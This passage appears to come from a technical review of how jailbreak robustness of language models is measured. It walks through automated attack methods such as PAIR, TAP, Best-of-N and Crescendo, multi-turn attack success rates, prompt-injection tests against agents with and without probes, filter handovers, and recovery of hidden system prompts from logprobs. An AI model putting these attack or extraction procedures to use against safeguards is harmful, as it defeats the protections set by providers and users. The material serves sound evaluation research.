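Image researchers had faced the same limit with classifiers that return a label and no scores. An attack that works from the label alone is called decision-based. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first one that was effective on large networks and natural photographs, the Boundary Attack. PGD starts from the original image and moves away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original:

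1. Start from random noise or, to get a particular wrong label, from a picture that has that label.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying equally far from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until the image stops getting closer, adjusting the step size so that about half of the sideways steps work.

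On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack's altered images ended up about as close to the originals as those from the best gradient attacks. It used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The Boundary Attack also got past defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success of gradient attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. Distillation only masked the gradients, which the Boundary Attack doesn't use.

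Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. These were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise. Later researchers tried to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions for altering an image without first finding exactly where the label flips along each.

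Step 1 is trivial for images, because noise is enough. For a jailbreak, finding any prompt that works is the whole problem, and the attacker has no reason to stay close to an original. Attacks on language models therefore rely instead on the target's written replies, which another language model can read.

### An attacker model that rewrites its prompts

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which sets one language model to attack another:

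1. The attacker model receives the forbidden goal and a general strategy, which is role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority.
2. It writes a prompt.
3. The target answers that prompt without seeing any earlier ones.
4. A judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
5. If it is not, the attacker model gets the answer and the verdict, comments on how well the prompt worked, and writes another.

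The researchers ran 30 such conversations for each request, with at most three rounds each, so PAIR never sent more than 90 queries per request. They used the open model Mixtral as the attacker and tested 100 harmful requests.

| Target | ASR | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
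| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | None |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows how a query count can be misread. Claude Instant's average is lower than GPT-4's, but it covers only the three requests that succeeded and excludes the 97 that reached the query limit.

PAIR's success seems to come more from trying varied prompts than from learning from refusals. In tests on Vicuna, most successes came in the first or second round of a conversation, and in conversations of more than 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. PAIR's prompts are ordinary readable text, which helped them transfer to other models. Prompts that worked on Vicuna broke GPT-4 in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes.

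### Branching, repetition and longer conversations

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) scores its prompts after each round, drops the weak ones and writes several new versions of the best, whereas PAIR continues every conversation, even unpromising ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of TAP that used 25 queries per request, with seven prompts in the first round and six in each of three more rounds. The prompts in the later rounds were all based on the two best so far. With a similar budget for every method, TAP was generally the strongest of the four methods tested when the target was much more capable than the attacker. Hofer and colleagues used the same kind of search in their direct attack on GPT-5.

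Best-of-N uses a program without an attacker model to make *N* randomly altered copies of the same request, send them all, and count a success if any reply is harmful. The program doesn't use refusals to improve the copies, so the method relies on the target responding differently to small changes. The success rate keeps rising with the number of copies, and earlier research cited by Panfilov and colleagues found that it follows a power law. A Best-of-N success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report *N*.

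All three methods start a new conversation with the target for each prompt. Crescendo, an automated attack from Microsoft, instead holds a conversation in which the target sees its own earlier answers. It approaches the forbidden subject gradually, so that no single message has to contain the full request. Panfilov and colleagues gave it three conversations of eight turns each. It did worse than PAIR and TAP overall but better on some of the more robust targets.

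Human testers can use any of these methods and can reuse a trick that worked on one request on all the others. Panfilov and colleagues note that people came up with multi-turn attacks and with splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, which automated searches did not find on their own. Human testing is expensive and hard to repeat. It also has no fixed procedure, so "human red-teaming", the usual term for people testing a system by attacking it, can mean ten minutes of effort or a week. The evidence on whether people or automated attackers do better is mixed. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study in which the best attacker models matched experienced people, but in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat the automated search.

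### Fifteen closed models in 2026

Conversations can expose failures in recent closed models that single prompts miss. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models. They sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 attacks in total in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, several turns |
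|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 over several turns, although the two look about equally safe in the first column. Across all 15 models, the multi-turn ASR ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30%.

Longer conversations did not always help the attacker. Amazon's Nova Lite had an ASR almost 35 points lower over several turns than on single prompts. A real attacker can choose either approach, so the higher ASR is the better measure of a model's weakness.

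Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, cut its multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points. Users of a product built on Grok may be unable to tell which mode it runs in.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add, so their figures don't describe any particular product. They also warn that the ranking could change with new runs or model updates. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

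### The gap between attacker and target

PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all use a language model to write the attacks, so their results depend on that model as well as the target. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target to study how much this matters. They measured each model's ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. For each pair, they recorded the highest ASR among the four attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

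More capable attackers did better, and more capable targets were harder to break. The researchers describe the relation with the logit, which turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number on a scale without ends:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, the gap between them is

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)$$

and the ASR follows a straight line on the logit scale:

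$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\delta+b$$

The researchers fitted a line for each target and took the median, which gave *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), used only PAIR and Crescendo on just over 500 pairs and gave *k* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.7. The best attacker in the study scored 62% on the exam. For an attacker with that score, the two formulas predict the following.

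| Target's exam score | Predicted ASR, first version | Predicted ASR, later version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 62% | 33% | 31% |
| 80% | 11% | 9% |
| 90% | 4% | 2% |

The later version added two attacks and more closed targets, but the predictions hardly changed. The curve for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, although the researchers had not used those results to fit it.

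Outsiders testing the strongest available model have no better model to attack it with. An equally capable attacker would have a gap of zero and a predicted ASR of 31%, but one is not readily available, because the strongest closed models tend to refuse such work and outsiders cannot remove their safety training. In the study, every closed reasoning model scored higher on the exam than every attacker. Outside tests with these methods will therefore tend to give a low ASR on the strongest model, partly because the attacker is weak. The developer is in a better position because it could use a version of its own model without the safety training.

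The result can also go out of date without any change to the target. The later formula predicts that an attacker scoring 62% succeeds in 9% of cases against a target scoring 80%. If someone releases an open model that also scores 80%, the predicted success rate against the same target rises to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

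They also use the formula to predict that human testers will become less effective once models surpass them. Assuming a human exam score of 89.8%, they predict an ASR of 31% on an equally capable model and 11% on one that scores 95%. This forecast is much weaker than the main result because no human took part in the experiment, and a person's skill at manipulating a chatbot may have little to do with an exam score. The logit also stretches the top of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%.

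Ability also can't be the whole explanation. Four early Llama models (the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B) were far more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median. The researchers think the cause was unusually strict safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless questions. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training, and the fit can't fully separate the two effects. In Cisco's test, Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn ASR was more than nine times that of Nova 2 Lite, which would be surprising if robustness depended mainly on ability.

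### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Two studies that report "the ASR of PAIR on GPT-4" may have measured different things, partly because they may have used different attacker models. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker but on only 69% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a larger model. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered and that it was harder to make it use the right format. When an attacker model refuses to write an attack, the result counts as a success for the target even though the target was not tested.

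Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Some of these models then answered the harmful question themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, so the researchers had to train them further on ordinary instructions. Outsiders can do this to a closed attacker model only if the company offers a fine-tuning service that allows it. A closed attacker can also change or disappear, which makes the experiment impossible to repeat. The team attributes the original success of Crescendo to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker, so a later test with a weaker model may be a poor replication.

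The choice of judge also affects the ASRs. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 examples. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it rarely labeled harmless answers harmful. But it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so the ASRs in their table may be too low. GPT-4 missed only 7% but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless answers.

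Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) showed that the judge's verdicts can be unstable. They tested PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and Crescendo on five open models and had the judge check each success up to ten times. When all ten checks had to agree, ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's dropping from 96% to 80%. Under the same rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut Crescendo's ASR from 86% to 32%. The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The researchers report that the attacks ranked in the same order throughout, with PAIR ahead of TAP, but Panfilov and colleagues had found TAP stronger than PAIR in most of their tests.

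Query budgets also differ between studies. PAIR's original limit was 90 queries per request, while Panfilov and colleagues allowed about 25. These counts leave out queries to the attacker model and the judge, which can cost more than the queries to the target. Some studies report the best result over all attempts, and others report only the result of the attempt that the attack itself rated highest. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge inside the attack improved the result for the top-rated attempt but made almost no difference to the best result over all attempts.

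Finally, a provider can suspend an account that sends many harmful requests. The tester then has to stop early or open new accounts, and any unfinished requests look like successful refusals unless the tester reports them separately. Open models don't have this problem, so a number of requests that is practical on an open model may be unrealistic on a closed one. Suspension is partly a real defence, because criminals can lose their accounts too, but it protects the service and doesn't show how robust the model is.

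### What a low success rate establishes

When PAIR breaks 3% of requests within 90 queries, someone who runs it with the same attacker model and budget will usually fail. That result is useful to a company that mostly worries about casual users with publicly available tools. It also allows a fair comparison between models that went through the same test. PAIR broke GPT-4 more easily than Claude Instant, though neither figure measures the best possible attack.

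A low attack success rate does not show that the model would withstand a different method. PAIR had a 0% success rate on Claude 2.1 and 4% on Llama-2-7B, but Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke both models on most requests once they could use prefilling or logprobs.

A low ASR at one query budget is also weak evidence of a low ASR at a larger one. The Boundary Attack would have looked like a failure if stopped after the first few hundred of its 1.2 million queries. A more informative report would show how the ASR grows with the number of queries, along with the attacker model's version, its refusal rate, and the same attack's results on other targets of similar ability. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure mainly reflects where the tester stopped. A flat curve is better evidence of robustness, but the attacker may only have stopped producing new ideas,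 as PAIR's did in its longest conversations.

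## Experiments on hidden system prompts and filters

When outsiders measure attack success rates (ASRs) on a closed model, they test the whole system behind the API, which can include a system prompt, filters and even a second model. They can rarely switch these additions off, so most evidence about what each one does comes from open systems that researchers build themselves and from developers' own reports.

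### What happens to a request

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the safety report that came out with it, explains how the company screens requests about hacking:

1. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, checks all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks a request.
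3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in place of Fable 5.1.

Anthropic has similar classifiers for biology and AI research, where Claude Opus 5 takes over. Its consumer app, claude.ai, adds a system prompt with safety instructions, while API developers can write their own or leave it out.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers may show users only a summary of it or nothing at all. Even professional testers can be wrong about whether reasoning is on. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, labelled some runs on Claude 5 models "without thinking", but a change in the API's default had left reasoning on. Gray Swan later found the error, and Anthropic corrected the results.

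### Where a refusal comes from

Suppose a tester tries 100 versions of a harmful request on a closed model and gets two harmful answers. If the system has a filter before the model and another after it, the chance that an attack succeeds is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{request passes})\times P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{request passes})\times P(\text{reply passes}\mid\text{model complies})$$

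An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% could mean that a filter stops 98 of 100 requests and the model answers the other two, or that there is no filter and the model itself refuses 98 times. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter doesn't recognise, the ASR could jump to almost 100% on the filtered system but would hardly change on the unfiltered one. The refusals could also come from the system prompt, in which case they may disappear when another company builds a product on the same model with its own prompt.

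How well a tester can separate these cases depends on what the API reveals. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) calls a system separable if outsiders can send text to each part on its own, as they can with open filters and some providers' moderation services. A system is semi-separable if outsiders can only query the whole system but can tell which part blocked them, which the paper says was true of the Claude Opus 4 API. If a system is inseparable, outsiders learn only that the request failed. Showing which part blocked a request helps testers explain their results, but it also helps attackers.

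When a provider passes requests to another model, testers can't be sure which model they are testing. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 4.8, using four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. The provider passed Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so part of Fable 5's score in such a comparison may come from Opus 4.8's replies unless the testers record which model wrote each one.

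### The same model with and without a system prompt

Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on the model behind Fable 5.1 both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the app's prompt. It left out the production filters both times, so the prompt should account for most of the difference in results.

| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
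| Harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate replies | 60% | 94% |
| Conversations about child safety: appropriate replies | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations about elections: appropriate replies | 90% | 88% |

The single requests covered 16 subjects in seven languages. The prompt cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from 5.33% to 0.47%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The results for conversations are less precise, with margins of error of up to 14 points. The prompt made a large difference to conversations about self-harm, but the two-point drop for elections is within the margin of error.

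The system prompt also changed the models' ranking. Without it, Fable 5.1 gave a smaller share of harmless replies than Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%), but on claude.ai Fable 5.1 gave a larger share (99.53% against 98.54%).

Without a system prompt, most of the gap between the two models came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit question and then give practical detail about a closely related topic. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many replies as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

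Developers can change a system prompt much faster than they can retrain a model. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic added an instruction that steers the model away from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope, which partly fixed a weakness its reviewers had found. API customers don't get that protection unless they add a similar instruction, which Anthropic encourages.

These tests used harmful requests and simulated users, not attacks designed to defeat the prompt. Chen and colleagues' experiments on open models give reason for caution, because the self-reminder defence they tested was also an added safety instruction, and it failed completely once the attack took it into account. The 99.53% is good evidence of how the app handles ordinary harmful requests but weak evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

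### Recovering a hidden prompt

A tester who could read the hidden prompt could copy it, test the model with and without it, and learn how much it contributes. Researchers have tried to reconstruct prompts from a model's outputs, a task called language model inversion. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson et al., 2025) uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These depend on the whole prompt, so they contain information about it even when the reply doesn't quote it.

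Earlier methods for recovering a hidden prompt used the probabilities from only one step of the reply, because the full list of probabilities at each step is very long. Nazir and colleagues compress each list without losing information, so they can use many steps. This is possible because a model computes every list from a few thousand numbers, a fact that Carlini and colleagues also used to measure the width of OpenAI's models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that each step would take about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277. They train a second model on two million example prompts to turn the compressed lists back into the prompt.

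On the open model Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 51.1% of ordinary prompts word for word, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. On two kinds of prompts it had not trained on, it recovered 60.5% of programming prompts but only 13.0% of the other set. Longer replies helped, probably because a chat model often paraphrases its instructions and may not get to the later ones until well into the reply. On the newer open model Llama 3 Instruct, the method recovered 32.6% of ordinary prompts exactly.

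System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues report a score, with a maximum of 100, that combines the share of the prompt's tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were in the prompt. The best version of the method scored 88.9 on ordinary prompts but only 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of system prompts. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Nazir and colleagues think safety training discourages models from revealing system prompts.

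That may be enough to give away a company's trade secret or show that a prompt covers a certain subject. It isn't enough to reproduce an experiment, because a missing "not" can reverse an instruction. The method also lost most of its advantage on models it had not been trained on, and an outsider would need more logprobs than closed APIs normally return. Nazir and colleagues say that providers can block it by removing logit bias, but they advise against relying only on the cost of the attack or on safety training to protect sensitive prompts. Even a perfect copy of the system prompt would reveal nothing about the filters.

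### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model in two versions with identical weights. Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. In principle, running the same attacks on both would show exactly what the filters add, but Anthropic mostly published different tests for each.

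| Test | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | Mythos 5.1, no added filters | Refused 90.3% |
| Malicious tasks on a computer | Mythos 5.1, no added filters | Refused 85.71% |
| Automated attacker with up to 400 calls, hacking tasks | Fable 5.1 with filters | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Two outside companies, over 13,000 requests in total | Fable 5.1 with filters | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
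| Public benchmark of prompt injections | Fable 5.1 with misuse filters | ASR of 1.0% within 15 attempts |

Anthropic did not publish its automated attacker's result on Mythos 5.1, so readers can't calculate how much of the resistance comes from the filters. Anthropic did measure Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with safeguards off, which shows what the filters restrict. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, without some of its usual defences, the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no such result for Fable 5.1, because the model's classifiers triggered on every hacking test and its score would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's.

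The names can also mislead a careful reader. In the chapter on hacking, "Fable 5.1" means the model with its filters. In the tests of harmful requests, it means the model with the claude.ai prompt but without the production filters. Anthropic explains the difference in the text, but someone could still mistake the 99.53% for the result of Fable 5.1's full safeguards.

Identical weights don't guarantee similar behaviour either. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that their alignment (how well a model's conduct matches the developer's intentions) would be similar because they shared an underlying model. Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests on the 5.1 versions with most safeguards switched on. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse overall because the older models that take over from it answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, though Anthropic adds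 that the older models are also less able to give dangerous help. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on forbidden hacking because it had no cybersecurity classifiers in this test.

### When an older model answers

The effect was much larger for prompt injection. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on earlier Claude models, ran it on newer ones with 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks, and later built a stronger version. Anthropic reports the results with and without its injection probes, which check material such as web pages and files for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. The misuse classifiers stayed on throughout. The table also includes similar tests of agents that use a computer or a browser.

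| Fable 5.1 in | ASR without injection probes | ASR with injection probes | Requests that older models answered | Successes on older models, without probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 95% | All |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 64% | All |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 10% | 1 of 2 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 16% | 21 of 29 |

In the browser test, the configuration with probes also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

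In the stronger coding attack, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the injected instruction in none of them. The cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic built to stop criminals from misusing the model, had passed other ordinary coding tasks to Opus 4.8, where the ASR works out at almost 90%. An outsider who ran this attack would have concluded that injections work on Fable 5.1 more than half the time. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

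The zero doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 is immune. The filter determined which requests it answered, and these may have been easier to resist. In the browser test, eight attacks succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself. Attacks that worked on earlier Claude models may also have suited Opus 4.8 better than Fable 5.1. On the public benchmark, which uses ready-made injections, the handover made no visible difference. The ASR was 0.06% when an older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

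### Hidden defences and real protection

Image researchers could expose gradient masking because they had the defences' code and models. Schwinn and colleagues credit this openness with spreading the norm of white-box evaluation. They add that many flawed defences fell to standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out, so the original tests failed as much from lack of effort as from lack of technique.

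Outsiders can't examine a company's private filter in the same way, so their failed attacks are as ambiguous as those on the image defences were. However, a filter that catches a harmful reply does prevent the harm, whereas gradient masking only hid the adversarial examples from the search.

McKenzie and colleagues studied how far standard tests can overstate a filter's strength by building an open system. They put one classifier before the open model Qwen3-14B and another after it. Each classifier *f* gives a text a score between 0 and 1, and the system returns the model's answer *m(q)* to a request *q* only if both scores are below their thresholds *t*:

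$$f_{\text{in}}(q)<t_{\text{in}}\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{out}}(m(q))<t_{\text{out}}$$

The researchers set the thresholds so that each system blocked 15% of harmless requests. That is more than most products could accept, so it favours the defence. Several published safety classifiers did badly even against standard attacks. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general open model that the researchers had shown a few examples. It cut the success rate of all three standard attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent use. An attack that the researchers designed for systems with several safeguards then succeeded in 71% of cases, and in 33% when they developed it on a substitute system without querying the target.

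A company could have published the 0% figure in good faith. Its own filters may be much better than the ones McKenzie and colleagues tested, which were all smaller than the model they protected, but outsiders have no comparable way to check.

The main argument for hidden filters, as for hidden logprobs, is that they hinder real attackers as well as testers. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for anything a defender keeps secret, that it be easy to replace and that attackers not be able to work it out by querying the system. A company can replace a filter far more easily than a model's weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company changed how one of Fable 5's safeguards worked within two days of the launch, and later added others after events that had led to an export control directive. Filters do less well on the second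 condition, because every blocked request gives attackers some information.

Providers can also watch for abuse over time. Anthropic's safety standard for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" them. The company's report on meeting that standard assesses how well it responds to new jailbreaks. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's filters, though it notes there is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Suspending accounts also stops some attackers, so a test that ignores suspensions will overstate the danger.

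This argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. On coding tasks, the probes cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate from more than half of attempts to about one in eight, but within 200 attempts it still broke 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without the probes. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same tasks and real attackers rarely get so many tries. But someone who plants an injection doesn't need an account with the provider and can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that reads it gives the attacker another attempt.

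## Repeated-sampling studies: how random outputs affect measured robustness

Repeating a request helps an attacker even if the text never changes, because a language model can refuse it once and comply later. The results of a test that sends each request only once therefore depend partly on chance.

### Temperature and sampling

The temperature *T* controls how a language model turns its logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens, into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a 2025 paper on monitoring commercial models, gives the standard formula:

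$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z_i* is the logit of token *i*. Suppose a harmful request leaves only two plausible first words, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model begins with "Sure" 12% of the time. This falls to 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 27% at a temperature of 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, and the model always begins with "Sorry".

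Many testers set the temperature to zero because this should give the same result every time. But it also roughly rounds each probability to 0% or 100%, so a request that would succeed 12% of the time looks perfectly safe. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning about this. In Miller's true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance.

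Some software also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the model picks the same tokens. But the probabilities can change between identical requests, so neither a seed nor a temperature of zero guarantees the same text.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the last 3.4. The amount lost depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes adding the same eight numbers in many random orders, which gave 102 different totals.

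The usual explanation for varying outputs was that a GPU does thousands of additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found this incomplete, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time. The company traced most of the variation to the way servers handle many customers at once:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch.
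2. The size of the batch affects how the software divides the additions among the GPU's cores.
3. A different division adds the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding errors change.
4. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can swap their order, and the model continues with a different text from there.

The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same batches. But a customer can't control how many other people are using the service, so the effect looks random from outside. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, also attributes most of the variation to changing batch sizes. On commercial services, consecutive requests may also go to different GPUs.

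To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

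The fix made the model slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Didenko and colleagues put the loss at about a third of a server's throughput, and note that commercial APIs don't guarantee deterministic output. The slowdown would matter for a service with millions of users, but much less for the research APIs that Schwinn and colleagues want companies to offer.

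### How much the hardware noise matters

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in token probabilities rather than in the text. They ran open models with up to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of GPU, placing each test question in batches of 2 to 16 requests and repeating each run 50 times. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

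These figures make the noise look smaller than it sometimes is, because most of the ten likeliest tokens have probabilities near zero and can hardly move. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The reason lies in the conversion from logits. With two possible tokens, a small change *δ* in the gap between their logits changes the probability *p* of the first by about

$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

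The same disturbance therefore moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as a probability of 99%.

In a safety test, hardware noise therefore mostly affects borderline requests. Noise won't change the outcome if a model is almost certain to start with a refusal, but at temperature zero it can decide the outcome if refusing and complying are nearly tied. At a normal temperature, random token sampling should usually matter more than the noise, although Fu and colleagues think the noise still has a noticeable effect. They found that it grew with batch size but not with model size. Their tests used one GPU at a time, which should be the best case, so a large commercial service may be noisier.

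### Identical requests to closed models

Monteuuis and colleagues tested jailbreaks only on open models, but they also checked two closed models for repeatability by sending each one 20 harmless prompts ten times at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, and about 9% for the open model Llama-3.1-8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. These rates don't rank the models in general, because the differences can also depend on the prompt and the length of the reply.

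Many newer closed models don't let customers choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove the temperature setting unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which they can do on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not mention a seed. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, as Opus 4.7 did.

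Other providers accept the temperature setting but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation as saying that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. In the study, that model answered the same question twice at temperature zero, and both final answers were correct but the working differed.

Testers of such models have to accept the provider's default settings, which may be secret. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) tested six commercial services in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, by sending each one 200 identical requests. The requests left out temperature and seed, and the paper had to record the providers' defaults as unknown.

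The same OpenAI rule removes logprobs when reasoning is on. This blocks the logprob attacks that worked on GPT-4o and prevents testers from seeing how close the model came to complying. Outside testers can then estimate the probability of compliance only by sending the request many times and counting how often the model complies.

### When a refusal turns into compliance

Outputs with different wording can express the same decision. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable answers to the same question, and a model can refuse a harmful request in many ways. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the decision itself changes. He sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply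 as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table shows how many received more than one label across the five replies at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
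| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

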